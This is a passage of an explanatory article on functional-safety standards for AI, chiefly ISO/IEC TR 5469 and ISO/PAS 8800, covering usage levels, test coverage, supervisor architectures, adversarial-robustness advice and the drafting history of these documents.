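SOTIF, UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 are mainly for vehicles. An engineer who wanted a neural network to stop a warehouse robot still had little to work from except IEC 61508 and its row on AI for fault correction. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report that addresses such cases. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Like all technical reports, it contains no requirements.

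### The drafters

*WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) names Takashi Egawa of Japan and Riccardo Mariani as the document's editors. Filip leads the ISO/IEC AI subcommittee's working group on trustworthiness, which produced the document. Egawa and Mariani told a 2022 workshop that the group worked in liaison with the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508.

The examples often name Nvidia's software. They list CUDA, cuDNN and TensorRT alongside other companies' tools, and describe TensorRT as certified. This suggests that people who knew Nvidia's tools helped with the text, though ISO and IEC say that naming a product is not an endorsement.

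The Japanese contribution is easier to trace. Annex C, on testing, consists mainly of rearranged quotations from the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). AIST confirmed in comments to the US standards institute NIST that the draft of TR 5469 included some of its results.

A complete draft of TR 5469 was out for comment by June 2022. Jones (2022), in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, told a mailing list for safety engineers that any change that wasn't editorial would send the draft back to the earliest stage, which committees dislike. In November 2022 the editors expected publication the following summer, but voting on the final draft ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023.

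### Technology classes and usage levels

The drafters sort AI technology by how far engineers can show that it is safe. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the three classes are:

- **Class I:** Engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards. A simple formula whose few numbers an engineer has checked would qualify.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
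- **Class III:** Neither existing standards nor any known additional methods are enough.

One product can contain components from several classes. The ordinary code libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

The usage level describes what the AI does. The robot examples in this table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for a warehouse robot |
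|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make decisions automatically | A network triggers a stop when someone is near |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but makes no automatic decisions | A network reports that a camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | Helps develop a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool writes part of the stopping software |
| B2 | Helps with development but makes no automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases |
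| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route planner changes how often the robot meets people |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function because engineers have separated the two | A network reads parcel labels on an isolated computer |

Combining the two scales gives the advice for each case:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Establish an appropriate set of requirements | No adequate methods known |
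| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the model must finish training before use. It may continue to learn in operation only at level D.

The scheme helps engineers, who sometimes treat all AI as equally forbidden, distinguish a network that stops a robot from one that reads labels. But the Class II advice is the same from A1 to C, so the table does not show how much more evidence a stopping function needs than a route planner. The drafters leave that to the engineer's own risk analysis.

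The boundary between Class II and Class III is also uncertain because it depends on whether the available methods reduce risk enough, which manufacturers and assessors often dispute. The drafters blur the boundary further by suggesting that statistical evidence can help justify Class III technology, for which their table lists no adequate methods.

### The three-stage realization principle

For Class II technology, engineers need a way to find the missing requirements. ISO/IEC TR 5469 uses a "three-stage realization principle", which divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from the data and from human knowledge, and processing new inputs to produce outputs.

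At each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, such as robustness to small changes in the input. They break each property into topics, find methods that address each topic, and set criteria for accepting the results. The criteria then support an overall argument, such as a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The main benefit is that engineers have to examine the data as well as the finished program. A dangerous output may result from a group of photographs missing from the data, which is a problem in the first stage.

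### A robot that stops near people

One of the drafters' examples is a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Its cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to everything in view. Conventional software turns these distances into a three-dimensional picture, checks whether the robot should stop, and signals the motor. The network is at usage level A1 because the robot acts on its output automatically.

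The engineers must specify what the network should do, verify that it does so, and understand its results. They must also consider how it responds to disturbed images and to a warehouse unlike the one in its training data. The drafters cover verification at the output stage in most detail. They ask what counts as a correct output, how the results relate to existing standards for safety sensors, whether the tests could miss a combination of factors, and when testing may stop.

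They suggest measuring performance for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and complete data sets. Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and processes 30 images a second. It travels 5 centimetres between images, so if the network misses a person in ten images in a row, the robot travels half a metre without detecting them. Two networks that each miss a person in 1% of images can therefore differ greatly in safety if one network's misses are scattered and the other's are consecutive, and only the measure for sequences shows this difference.

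The test data must also match the hazard analysis. The drafters list four criteria, which for the hazard of hitting a kneeling worker would be:

1. The data include kneeling workers.
2. They cover the reasonable variations, such as a worker half hidden by a pallet.
3. They are numerous and diverse enough for each variation.
4. The network's results stay stable when an image changes in ways that should not matter.

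Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If the team describes each image by posture, clothing, lighting and how much of the person is hidden, with five values for each, there are 625 combinations. Twenty-five well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of values, and 125 can cover every group of three. Under AIST's method, as Annex C presents it, teams should cover pairs for medium-level requirements and choose a stricter measure, such as groups of three, for serious risks. A team that covered only pairs could miss a kneeling worker in dark clothes in dim light, even if its images included every pair of those conditions.

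The drafters put the robot's network in Class II because they can identify methods for each desired property. But they set no maximum error or minimum number of test images, so two manufacturers could follow the example step by step and accept very different robots.

### Supervision, redundancy and monitoring

The drafters prefer a system that can tolerate a network failure over one that relies only on a better network. They describe three architectures. A monitor can switch to a simpler back-up when it detects a problem, a supervisor can keep the network's commands within safe limits, or several networks can vote.

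For the robot, a supervisor could calculate

h = d − v²/2b − m,

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, v the robot's speed, b its braking rate and m a safety margin. The robot can stop in time as long as h is not negative. At 1.5 metres per second, with braking of 1.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 metres, the supervisor must start braking when an obstacle is one metre away. This is a simple example of a barrier function, a calculation that marks the edge of the region in which a system can remain safe.

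But the supervisor needs a value for d. If it uses the network's estimate, it will repeat the network's mistakes. A laser scanner could measure the distance independently, but the scanner and a conventional program could then perform the whole safety function, with the network at usage level C. The drafters suggest such a redesign for cases where engineers cannot build a reliable test. It is often the easiest way to satisfy an assessor, though it gives up any safety improvement the network could have brought. The drafters also warn that very tight limits make the network behave like the limiter, so there is little point in having the network.

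Redundancy works best when the networks differ. The drafters suggest using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware, among other things. They also propose using simulation to demonstrate that the networks have no failures in common, but simulation cannot rule out shared failures that occur only in scenes nobody has simulated.

A monitor can check the network's inputs and outputs, as in the eleven companies' white paper, or its internal signals. Internal signals can show how uncertain the network is, but the drafters caution that classifiers "often fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs".

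A monitor that detects only unfamiliar images will also miss concept drift, in which the right answer changes even though the inputs look the same. In the drafters' example, a model estimates how close an operator can safely get to a machine. If the owner later runs the machine faster, the safe distance grows, but the sensor readings remain familiar and the model gives the old answer.

### Training for robustness

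ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends several ways to make the network itself more reliable. Regularization discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Fault-aware training simulates hardware errors during training so the network learns to tolerate them. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as rotated ones.

For adversarial examples, their main method is adversarial training. In ordinary training, the algorithm adjusts the weights w to minimise the average of loss(x, y; w), where x is an image and y its correct label. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of

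max loss(x + r, y; w), taken over every change r no larger than ε.

The algorithm searches for the most harmful small change to each image and then adjusts the weights to reduce the harm. This makes training slower, and the result depends on ε, the maximum size of the change. A network trained against very faint changes may still fail against stickers.

Some methods can prove that no change to the input below a certain size will alter a network's output. Annex C recommends such formal checks for high-level requirements. Elsewhere, the drafters acknowledge that these guarantees are hard to extend to large networks, so manufacturers may be unable to follow their strictest advice for many of the networks they want to use.

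### Annex A and the old software tables

Annex A has 19 tables that interpret each software technique in IEC 61508-3 for AI. It mainly distinguishes code that stays the same for every application, such as a mathematics library, from the model trained for one application. For example, the drafters consider coding standards suitable for the library but very difficult to apply to the model. They suggest limiting the number of nodes, connections or layers in a network, because the number of lines of code is a poor measure of its size.

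This distinction matters in practice because a mistake in the library can make a well-trained network give wrong answers, and engineers already know how to find such mistakes. Many manufacturers could do much of this work without waiting for a new standard.

In most rows, the drafters state only that a technique also applies to AI elements, which is sometimes too generous. They say this of equivalence class testing, although adversarial examples had shown that a network may not treat similar inputs alike. The annex formally covers only Class I elements, for which the statement is reasonable, but many of its comments concern neural networks. An engineer who looked up a single row could easily apply it to a Class II model.

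The drafters accept the 100% code coverage targets for the code that describes a model, but note that the result is less informative than for conventional software and that covering the range of possible inputs can be difficult.

### What the bibliography contains

The bibliography is numbered to 159 but skips number 9. About a third of the entries are standards, guidelines and textbooks. The other 108 are research works, mostly papers, but only 99 are distinct because eight papers are listed more than once. These include the adversarial example papers by Szegedy and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues, and a paper by Madry and colleagues on adversarial training, which is listed three times.

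The repetition suggests that different people wrote different clauses and that nobody merged their references. Another sign of hurried editing is that an example about a car's perception system names a network called DriveNet but cites a paper on detecting distracted drivers.

Sorted by title, with some borderline cases, the 99 works cover these subjects:

| Subject | Works |
|---|---|
| Attacks on models and defences against them | 28 |
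| Explaining decisions, including attention methods | 21 |
| Hardware faults, redundancy and fault tolerance | 15 |
| Drift and unfamiliar inputs | 10 |
| Testing, safety analysis, training methods and other subjects | 25 |

The drafters drew on far more machine learning research than did the drafters of the 2022 SOTIF standard, whose bibliography has six entries on machine learning. Attacks are the most common subject of the research they used, although SOTIF leaves attacks to security engineers.

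Ten of the works date from before 2012, 17 from 2012 to 2015, 36 from 2016 to 2018, and 35 from 2019 to 2021. One has no date, and the count uses a preprint's original year where the entry shows it. The most common year is 2017, with 16 works. None is dated later than 2021, although TR 5469 was published in 2024. Some of the standards in the same list date from 2023, so the editors updated those references but left the research references as they were when the draft went out for comment.

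### Defences that researchers had already broken

By 2018, researchers had broken several of the defences that TR 5469 describes. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in 2016 and MagNet in 2017. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defeated defences based on random resizing and on transforming the input image, and partly defeated Defense-GAN. TR 5469's bibliography includes the 2017 paper on MagNet but not the other two papers.

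| Defence | Clause | What the drafters say about its limits |
|---|---|---|
| MagNet, Defense-GAN | 8.5 | Both have failed in some scenarios |
| Random resizing, image transformations | 8.5 | Effective, but not sufficient under all circumstances |
| Random self-ensemble | 8.5 and 10.3 | The same warning in 8.5, none in 10.3 |
| Defensive distillation | 10.3 | No warning that attackers can defeat it |

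Clause 8.5 describes the risks fairly carefully. For defences that transform the input, the drafters recommend a test called expectation over transformation. An attacker who does not know how the system will resize or compress an image can search for a small change that makes the average probability of the wrong label high across many random transformations. Athalye and colleagues used this method against randomized defences. An engineer who followed the advice would probably discover the weakness in such a defence without reading their paper.

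However, the evidence for the warning about Defense-GAN is weak. The drafters cite the MagNet paper from November 2017, but their own entry for Defense-GAN is dated May 2018. The MagNet paper's title does not mention Defense-GAN either.

Clause 10.3, which recommends measures, is less careful. In distillation, a second network learns from the first network's probabilities, such as 90% "stop sign" and 10% "speed limit", rather than from fixed labels. The drafters write that this provides "gradient masking protection against adversarial attacks". Masking hides the gradient that guides an attacker, but the network's mistakes remain. An attacker can still find them with a better search, or reuse an image made to fool another network.

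The citations of the random self-ensemble paper are similarly uncoordinated. Clause 8.5 cites it among the randomized defences that need caution, while clause 10.3 cites it under a different reference number as an example of robust learning. An engineer looking for a solution would probably go to clause 10.3 and never see the caution.

### Ladkin's criticism

*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) points out that courts and other organisations treat even informative IEC documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice, so an outdated recommendation can matter even though nobody has to follow it. Ladkin himself criticises how the drafters picture an AI system.

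As Ladkin quotes TR 5469, an AI system combines a model, which holds knowledge, with an algorithm, which uses that knowledge to produce an output such as a prediction. He compares the model to an oracle that the algorithm consults. This description fits some systems, such as theorem provers, but not adaptive control. In NASA's experiments with a modified F-15, a neural network helped control the plane and could compensate for damaged control surfaces. The network operated without being queried by other software, and its output affected the plane's movement, which changed what the sensors measured next.

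Ladkin also objects that the drafters treat the algorithm much like a software library that engineers can check under IEC 61508. In adaptive control, the component that gives the commands contains the neural network, so checking that component is the hard part.

The published text addresses some of these criticisms. Ladkin's quotations differ from it and seem to come from an earlier draft. The published version divides an AI system into a model and its parameters, and defines "AI model", a term Ladkin says the drafters left undefined. The drafters also state that learned parameters can be too complex to understand or verify, a description that fits a controller's weights.

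But the NASA network also kept learning during flight, which the drafters allow only at usage level D, where the AI cannot affect safety. They acknowledge in a note that their diagram of the three stages leaves out feedback loops. Adaptive controllers of this kind are therefore outside the scheme, as Ladkin argued. Excluding them may be sensible while nobody knows how to verify them, but the drafters could have stated the exclusion more prominently than in a footnote to a table.

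Ladkin proposes assessing a model by its precision (whether the questions it is given have definite answers), accuracy (whether it answers them correctly) and traceability (whether it can justify its answers). He adds that a network should make the same decisions whatever the order of its training data. This requirement would be useful because engineers can test it by retraining a network on the same images in a different order and comparing the results.

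### From advice to requirements

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification on functional safety and AI, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal for comment. According to the proposal, existing functional safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt the technology.

The organisations first planned a single document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*. On 6 May 2024 they closed that project and registered three parts. Part 1 is for requirements, Part 2 for guidance and Part 3 for examples. The AI subcommittee now shares the work with IEC's functional safety committee, which had only a liaison role for TR 5469. Egawa and Mariani are still involved, and presented the joint group's work at a 2024 workshop, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC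 42's *SC 42 Chair Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (2024).

The scope of Part 1, which DIN reproduces, covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469 and adds AI tools that help to verify safety functions. Part 1 is meant to set requirements for processes, methods, techniques and architectures, for use with existing functional safety standards. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, Part 2 would cover the same subjects but give only guidance. A research finding in TR 5469 will therefore become a requirement only if the committee puts the corresponding measure in Part 1.

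Whether a provision goes in Part 1 or Part 2 could matter a great deal for the warehouse robot. If Part 1 requires test data for every hazard in the risk analysis, an assessor can reject a robot whose developers never tested it on kneeling workers. In Part 2, the same provision would only be advice. The committee can also correct the advice on distillation before it becomes binding.

*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, an October 2025 mailing list thread, gives some idea of the direction. Before the group met in Sydney that week, one contributor worried about people who put data into a system and cheer when it behaves well. He wanted AI developers to learn about managing requirements, controlling versions and proving that a concept is valid. These are established functional safety practices, and a committee can probably agree on them more easily than on a maximum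 error rate for a neural network.

The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, on the 11th according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* and on the 10th according to IEC's record. That is the latest recorded stage for the examples. The committee must respond to the comments before the draft can go to a final vote.

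## ISO/PAS 8800 and the ISO 8800 series, 2021 to 2026

TR 5469 gives advice on AI in any kind of safety equipment, while ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, contains requirements for carmakers. ISO released it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, written by the same subcommittee as ISO 26262 and the SOTIF standard. Its project leader, Simon Burton, had published research on machine learning safety since 2017. During drafting, he proposed in print that the document should use one of his own ideas, which makes the influence of research unusually easy to trace.

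### Simon Burton's route to the committee

Burton started a doctorate on the automated verification of safety-critical software in 1997. He then worked in the car industry for 20 years, finally as Bosch's director of vehicle systems safety. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Portrait of Simon Burton*, he became a visiting professor at the University of York in 2019 and joined Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich, in September 2020. By July 2024 he held a chair at York, led ISO's working group on AI in road vehicles and headed the ISO/PAS 8800 project, according to the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024).

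He was also a fellow of the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which studied autonomous systems across several industries. In the university's *Shaping the problems that need solving to enable the safe introduction*, he complained that these industries' structures had become "calcified", particularly in how they set standards.

The project's two main tasks, according to the proposal, BSI's *ISO/NP PAS 8800 Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, were to fill the gaps that ISO 26262 left for AI and to reconcile the advice in the annexes of the SOTIF standard and ISO/TR 4804. ISO presented the project to the UN's vehicle regulators in September 2021 (ISO, 2021). ISO published the document more than three years later, which is slow for a type of document it intends for urgent needs. Experts from industry and universities in 17 countries took part, according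 to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*.

### From a safety argument to a causal model

In 2017 Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann outlined a safety argument for a neural network that detects objects for a driverless car. The argument's main claim was that the remaining risk from the network's shortcomings is acceptable. ISO 26262 offered no way to support such a claim, so they listed the known causes of failure and wrote a smaller claim about each.

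The table compares these five claims with the 2024 document. It draws on ISO's table of contents and on *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which restates many of the requirements.

| Claim in 2017 | Treatment in ISO/PAS 8800 | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| The training data reflect the conditions of use | The team must look for gaps in the data that could violate a safety requirement | Requirement |
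| The network copes with distribution shift | An informative annex covers mitigation | At least guidance |
| It behaves consistently in critical situations, even on adversarial examples | Tests must adequately cover the specified inputs, but no heading mentions adversarial examples | Requirement in part |
| It works in the car as it did on the training computers | The team must identify the differences and assess their effect on safety | Requirement |
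| It tolerates changes to the system around it, such as a new camera | The team must validate the AI inside the larger system | Requirement in part |

The match does not prove that ISO took these points from Burton, because he and his co-authors had drawn on other researchers. They took distribution shift, for example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. There is better evidence of where ISO got a later idea.

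*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapted the chain of fault, error and failure that engineers already use for problems such as a stuck switch. Suppose a network has not learned to recognise wheelchair users because its training data contain few of them. This gap is called an insufficiency. When a wheelchair user crosses the road, which is the triggering condition, the network makes an error by reporting nothing. The error becomes a failure only if later checks, such as a comparison with radar, also miss the person. Engineers can therefore intervene by improving the data, the model or the checks.

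Burton expressed the safety requirement on the network M as a contract. For every input i that meets the assumptions A, the output must satisfy a guarantee G:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

The assumptions might be that the camera is clean and the person is within 50 metres, and the guarantee that the network places a box around the person. Nobody can prove this for every possible image, so Burton weakened the condition to

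P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC,

where AC is the acceptance criterion, such as 99.9%. The probability gives each input a weight according to how often it occurs in the operational design domain. Engineers never know these frequencies exactly, so any failure rate they measure is an approximation.

He therefore wanted to combine four categories of evidence, which were direct measurement of the failure rate, tests for particular weaknesses in the model, measures that catch errors during driving, and measures taken during design. Measures that catch errors during driving can change which model is best. In an invented example, a developer can run the same pedestrian detector at two sensitivities, and later checks catch half of the missed pedestrians and 99% of the false detections.

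| Per million images | Low sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 100 | 40 |
| False detections | 100 | 1,000 |
| Misses that remain after the checks | 50 | 20 |
| False detections that remain after the checks | 1 | 10 |

At high sensitivity, the detector makes five times as many errors, so a researcher comparing models by total errors would reject it. But in the car, it leaves fewer errors and far fewer missed pedestrians. This is a good argument against judging a safety component by the usual machine learning scores alone.

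Burton ended the paper by proposing that ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 refer to a causal model of this kind. BSI's summary of the project proposal had not mentioned one. ISO states in the published introduction that the document proposes a causal model and uses it to derive safety requirements and ways to reduce risk. The document also has a section called "Categories of evidence". The idea clearly went from the paper into the specification, and it helped that Burton led the committee he was addressing.

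### KI Absicherung and AMLAS

The causal model is also linked to KI Absicherung ("AI assurance"), a German research project that ran from July 2019 to June 2022. Volkswagen led the project's 24 partners, including BMW, Bosch, Continental and Fraunhofer IKS. The German government paid €19.2 million of the €41 million budget, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. The partners used pedestrian detection to develop a method for arguing that a learned component is safe. Teams from fortiss, a research institute in Munich, worked on measuring how complete a test set is and how much disturbance a network tolerates, according to fortiss's *KI Absicherung*.

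Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the results would go to the ISO/PAS 8800 committee, but the announcement does not establish what the committee used. The causal model is firmer evidence of the project's influence. Burton notes that he and four co-authors first introduced it informally in a book chapter, and their research for that chapter was part of KI Absicherung. The model therefore reached ISO from a project that included several large carmakers and suppliers.

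The evidence linking AMLAS, the method from York, to ISO/PAS 8800 consists mainly of personal connections. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a safety case for a learned component in six stages, from defining its scope to deploying it. Two members of the AMLAS team, Hawkins and Ibrahim Habli, had written a paper on safety evidence for machine learning with Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019). Hawkins also sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee's work.

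AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 have a similar structure. In both, engineers start with the safety requirements of the whole system, derive requirements for the learned component and its data, and then verify the trained model. Any such method would naturally follow this order, so the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) report in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* that AMLAS has supported industry guidance for cars, among other fields. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 does not mention AMLAS, but nearly all the related publications it discusses are from ISO and IEC. In healthcare, by contrast, a draft British standard, BS 30440, referred to AMLAS by name, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Sculpting complex safety data*.

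### The requirements, step by step

ISO considers AI applications too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project must therefore build its own assurance argument, much like the safety case in UL 4600. The steps below form a cycle, and a team that finds a problem late may have to return to an earlier step.

Engineers first analyse the hazards of the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, a step that ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover. They pass the resulting safety requirements to the team responsible for the AI system. That team defines the system's range of inputs and refines the requirements. It must trace each refined requirement either to something the vehicle needs or to a possible cause of mistakes. If the AI system meets a requirement only in daylight, for example, the team must report this to the vehicle engineers,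 who can then restrict driving at night.

During design, the team must justify its choice of AI technology and show why its measures against errors are sufficient. These measures can include a second network or a check on the first network's output. The team must also consider the car's computer, because compressing a network to fit a small chip may change its output.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) requires teams to plan how they will collect, check and maintain each dataset, and to analyse how gaps in it could make the car unsafe. The 2019 SOTIF document had only suggested asking how bias could enter the data.

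**Verification and safety analysis.** Every test of an AI component must have a pass/fail criterion. The team tests the components first, then the complete AI system, then that system within the vehicle's larger system. ISO suggests choosing tests with methods from ISO 26262, including equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs expected to be handled the same way. A network, however, may treat two nearly identical images differently. The team must also analyse how wrong outputs could violate the safety requirements. An informative annex demonstrates this analysis with STPA, a method for finding unsafe control actions, such as a braking command that comes too late.

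The team builds an assurance argument from numerical targets and other reasons for confidence, then evaluates whether it holds. A measured miss rate, for instance, is more convincing if the team can also explain why the test images resemble real traffic.

The ISO/PAS 8800 clause on cars in use covers collecting data from the road, evaluating new risks, and retraining the model. A retrained model goes through validation and approval again. The clause also covers periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, because traffic may change even if the model does not.

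Most of the requirements Hawkins restates oblige a team to analyse, justify or document something. The measures have to be "sufficient", but the team decides what that means and defends its decision. An assessor can easily object to a missing analysis, but has less basis for objecting when a manufacturer has done every analysis and accepted a high error rate.

### Worked examples: SMIRK and a stop sign

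In April 2022, while ISO was still drafting, ten researchers from the Swedish institute RISE, Lund University and four companies in Gothenburg published the first detailed public example, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They followed AMLAS to write a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator and has a deliberately narrow operational design domain. The example shows how the parts of a safety argument fit together, but success in a simulator is limited evidence of safety on real streets.

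Hawkins applied ISO/PAS 8800 itself to a network that recognises traffic signs. His example starts with the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. The camera photographs each sign many times as the car approaches, so the engineers convert this number into requirements for single images:

- The network detects a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of images.
- Where there is no stop sign, it correctly reports none with a probability above 99% per image.
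- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

As with the warehouse robot, it matters whether the network's misses are scattered or consecutive. If each sign appeared in the same number of images, a network could meet the first requirement while detecting nineteen signs out of twenty in every image and never detecting the twentieth. The car could then drive past one stop sign in twenty. The team therefore also needs a limit on consecutive misses, which Burton had included in his example of a pedestrian detector.

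False detections pose a similar problem. At ten images a second, a 1% error rate means one false stop sign detection every ten seconds on average. If the software brakes only after three detections in a row, and the errors are independent, it would brake for a false stop sign about once every 28 hours. But an advertising board that resembles a stop sign may cause a false detection in every image.

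Hawkins next combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which reflects how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how well its boxes fit. The network must score at least 0.90. A good result on one requirement can offset a poor result on another, so Hawkins requires the team to justify the threshold. His example does not include the calculation.

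The network must reach this score in varied conditions. Rain, fog and glare each have four levels, and ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign each have three, which makes 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. One image of every kind of sign in every combination would take 74,304 images, though some combinations, such as strong glare in thick fog, may not occur. The team finds that the dataset has too few images of heavy rain and adds artificial ones, some from a generative AI model. People check a random sample of these.

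The photographs come from Germany, but the car will drive in Britain. The team checks that the two cameras are comparable and removes signs that Britain does not use. However, the data must include equal numbers of every British sign, and some British signs have no German counterpart, so a team following the example closely would need to collect more photographs.

People who did not develop the model prepare the final test data, which includes cases that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the scale the testers use. Hawkins suggests that such a result could lead the vehicle's engineers to limit how much fog the system operates in. To enforce the limit, they would first have to convert 0.5 into something the car can measure, such as visibility in metres.

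### What ISO left out

ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning in general, without detailing specific methods such as deep neural networks. This should help it stay current. TR 5469 named particular defences against adversarial examples, and researchers had broken several of them years before the report was published. But deep networks do much of the perception in modern driving systems, so carmakers have to look elsewhere for detailed methods for their most common case.

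The eight annexes contain more technical advice, all of it informative. ISO's August 2024 draft has sections on unfamiliar inputs, distribution shift, robust learning, calibrating a model's confidence and identifying which parts of an image influenced the model. Neither the draft's table of contents nor the final one lists adversarial attacks, though the section on robust learning may deal with them. The draft includes distillation among measures for the computer in the car, which suggests that it is meant to produce a smaller network rather than to protect against attackers, as in TR 5469.

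Another annex identifies what in ISO 26262 does not suit machine learning, as Salay and colleagues had done in 2017. Burton knew their analysis, because he and his co-authors cited it in the book chapter that introduced the causal model. It is unclear whether the annex relies on it, since any careful reader of ISO 26262 would find many of the same gaps.

### End-to-end driving and language models

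ISO does not restrict the document to particular AI methods or vehicle functions. The document therefore covers end-to-end models, which drive directly from camera images, if they are in production cars and their behaviour affects safety.

Applying the document to an end-to-end model would still be difficult. The detailed section on deriving requirements is about supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Developers can train an end-to-end model this way on recordings of human drivers, but a recording shows only what one driver did, and other manoeuvres might have been equally safe. Burton and his co-authors noted in 2017 that the requirements for such a system are necessarily abstract, such as avoiding collisions with other vehicles. Testers can compare the sign detector's boxes with the correct ones, but they have to judge an end-to-end model's driving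 as a whole, and identifying which training images caused a bad decision is much harder.

Whether ISO's guidance covers a language model in a car depends on what the model does and where it runs. The guidance applies wherever engineers can foreseeably assign safety requirements to the AI.

| Use of a language model | Does ISO/PAS 8800 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Interprets traffic scenes for the driving software, on a computer in the car | Yes |
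| Chooses music and cannot affect any safety function | No |
| Sends traffic warnings to the car from a remote server | Only its interaction with the car, though its developers may use the document as a reference |
| Writes test cases for engineers | No specific guidance |

The table of contents does not mention language models and has no entry on problems typical of them, such as invented facts or instructions hidden in text, so the entries apply ISO's general rules. An engineer could treat an invented road sign as another functional insufficiency and follow the usual steps, but the range of possible inputs would be much harder to define for a language model than for a camera that only has to find stop signs.

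### First applications and the ISO 8800 series

Researchers have produced several of the early applications of ISO/PAS 8800. Safe AI Engineering, a German project with 24 partners, is developing a safety argument for AI in automated driving and builds on the group of projects that included KI Absicherung, according to DLR's *When AI takes the wheel* (2025). Its methods include ISO/PAS 8800 (Fraunhofer IKS, *Safe AI Engineering*). Outside the car industry, a Fraunhofer IKS white paper on detecting people near industrial machines cites the document's iterative development process as a pioneering example. These projects show that engineers find the process usable, but not that cars developed this way have fewer accidents.

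ISO is preparing more examples. On 2 June 2026, its working group on AI in road vehicles began a technical report, ISO/AWI TR 25016, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. The report will not be binding, but it could be useful if it included the calculations that connect a vehicle's safety target with a network's test score, which Hawkins left out.

The larger change came on 7 October 2026, when ISO registered two parts of a new ISO 8800 series as projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning, and the scope allows for extensions to new methods. The series could therefore include a part on end-to-end driving or language models, but neither registered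 part is specifically about them.

ISO/PAS 8800 reaches its six-year limit in December 2030 and will lapse unless it is replaced by then. The 2026 rules give both parts until October 2029, counted from registration, to reach their final vote, or until October 2030 with an extension. An International Standard needs broader agreement than a publicly available specification, and members who accepted a requirement as provisional in 2024 may argue about it again before making it part of a long-lasting standard.

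### The UN working group on AI

An informal working group on AI at WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, is preparing a reference document for regulators. In April 2026 the group had a draft catalogue of 23 risks, from poor training data to changes in traffic after release. For each risk, the catalogue lists relevant provisions in ISO/PAS 8800, the EU's AI Act and other sources, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The international associations of carmakers and suppliers contributed a version with 14 risks. Britain proposed adding six risks about how companies organise their work, including a lack of independence between a system's developers and the people who verify it.

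The April draft covered end-to-end driving as well as separate systems for perception, planning and control. At a meeting in London on 3 and 4 June, the group heard a presentation on ISO/PAS 8800 and limited the document's use cases to driving functions, which include end-to-end driving but not ordinary voice assistants. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group then submitted the document to WP.29 and asked for another year to present a formal version in June 2027.

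A reference document could increase the influence of ISO/PAS 8800 without obliging carmakers to follow it, because a regulator asking how a manufacturer handles distribution shift would find the relevant ISO provisions listed beside that risk. If a later UN regulation required manufacturers to address the risks in the catalogue, many would probably use ISO/PAS 8800 or its successor to show that they had done so.

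## How long findings took to reach a standard

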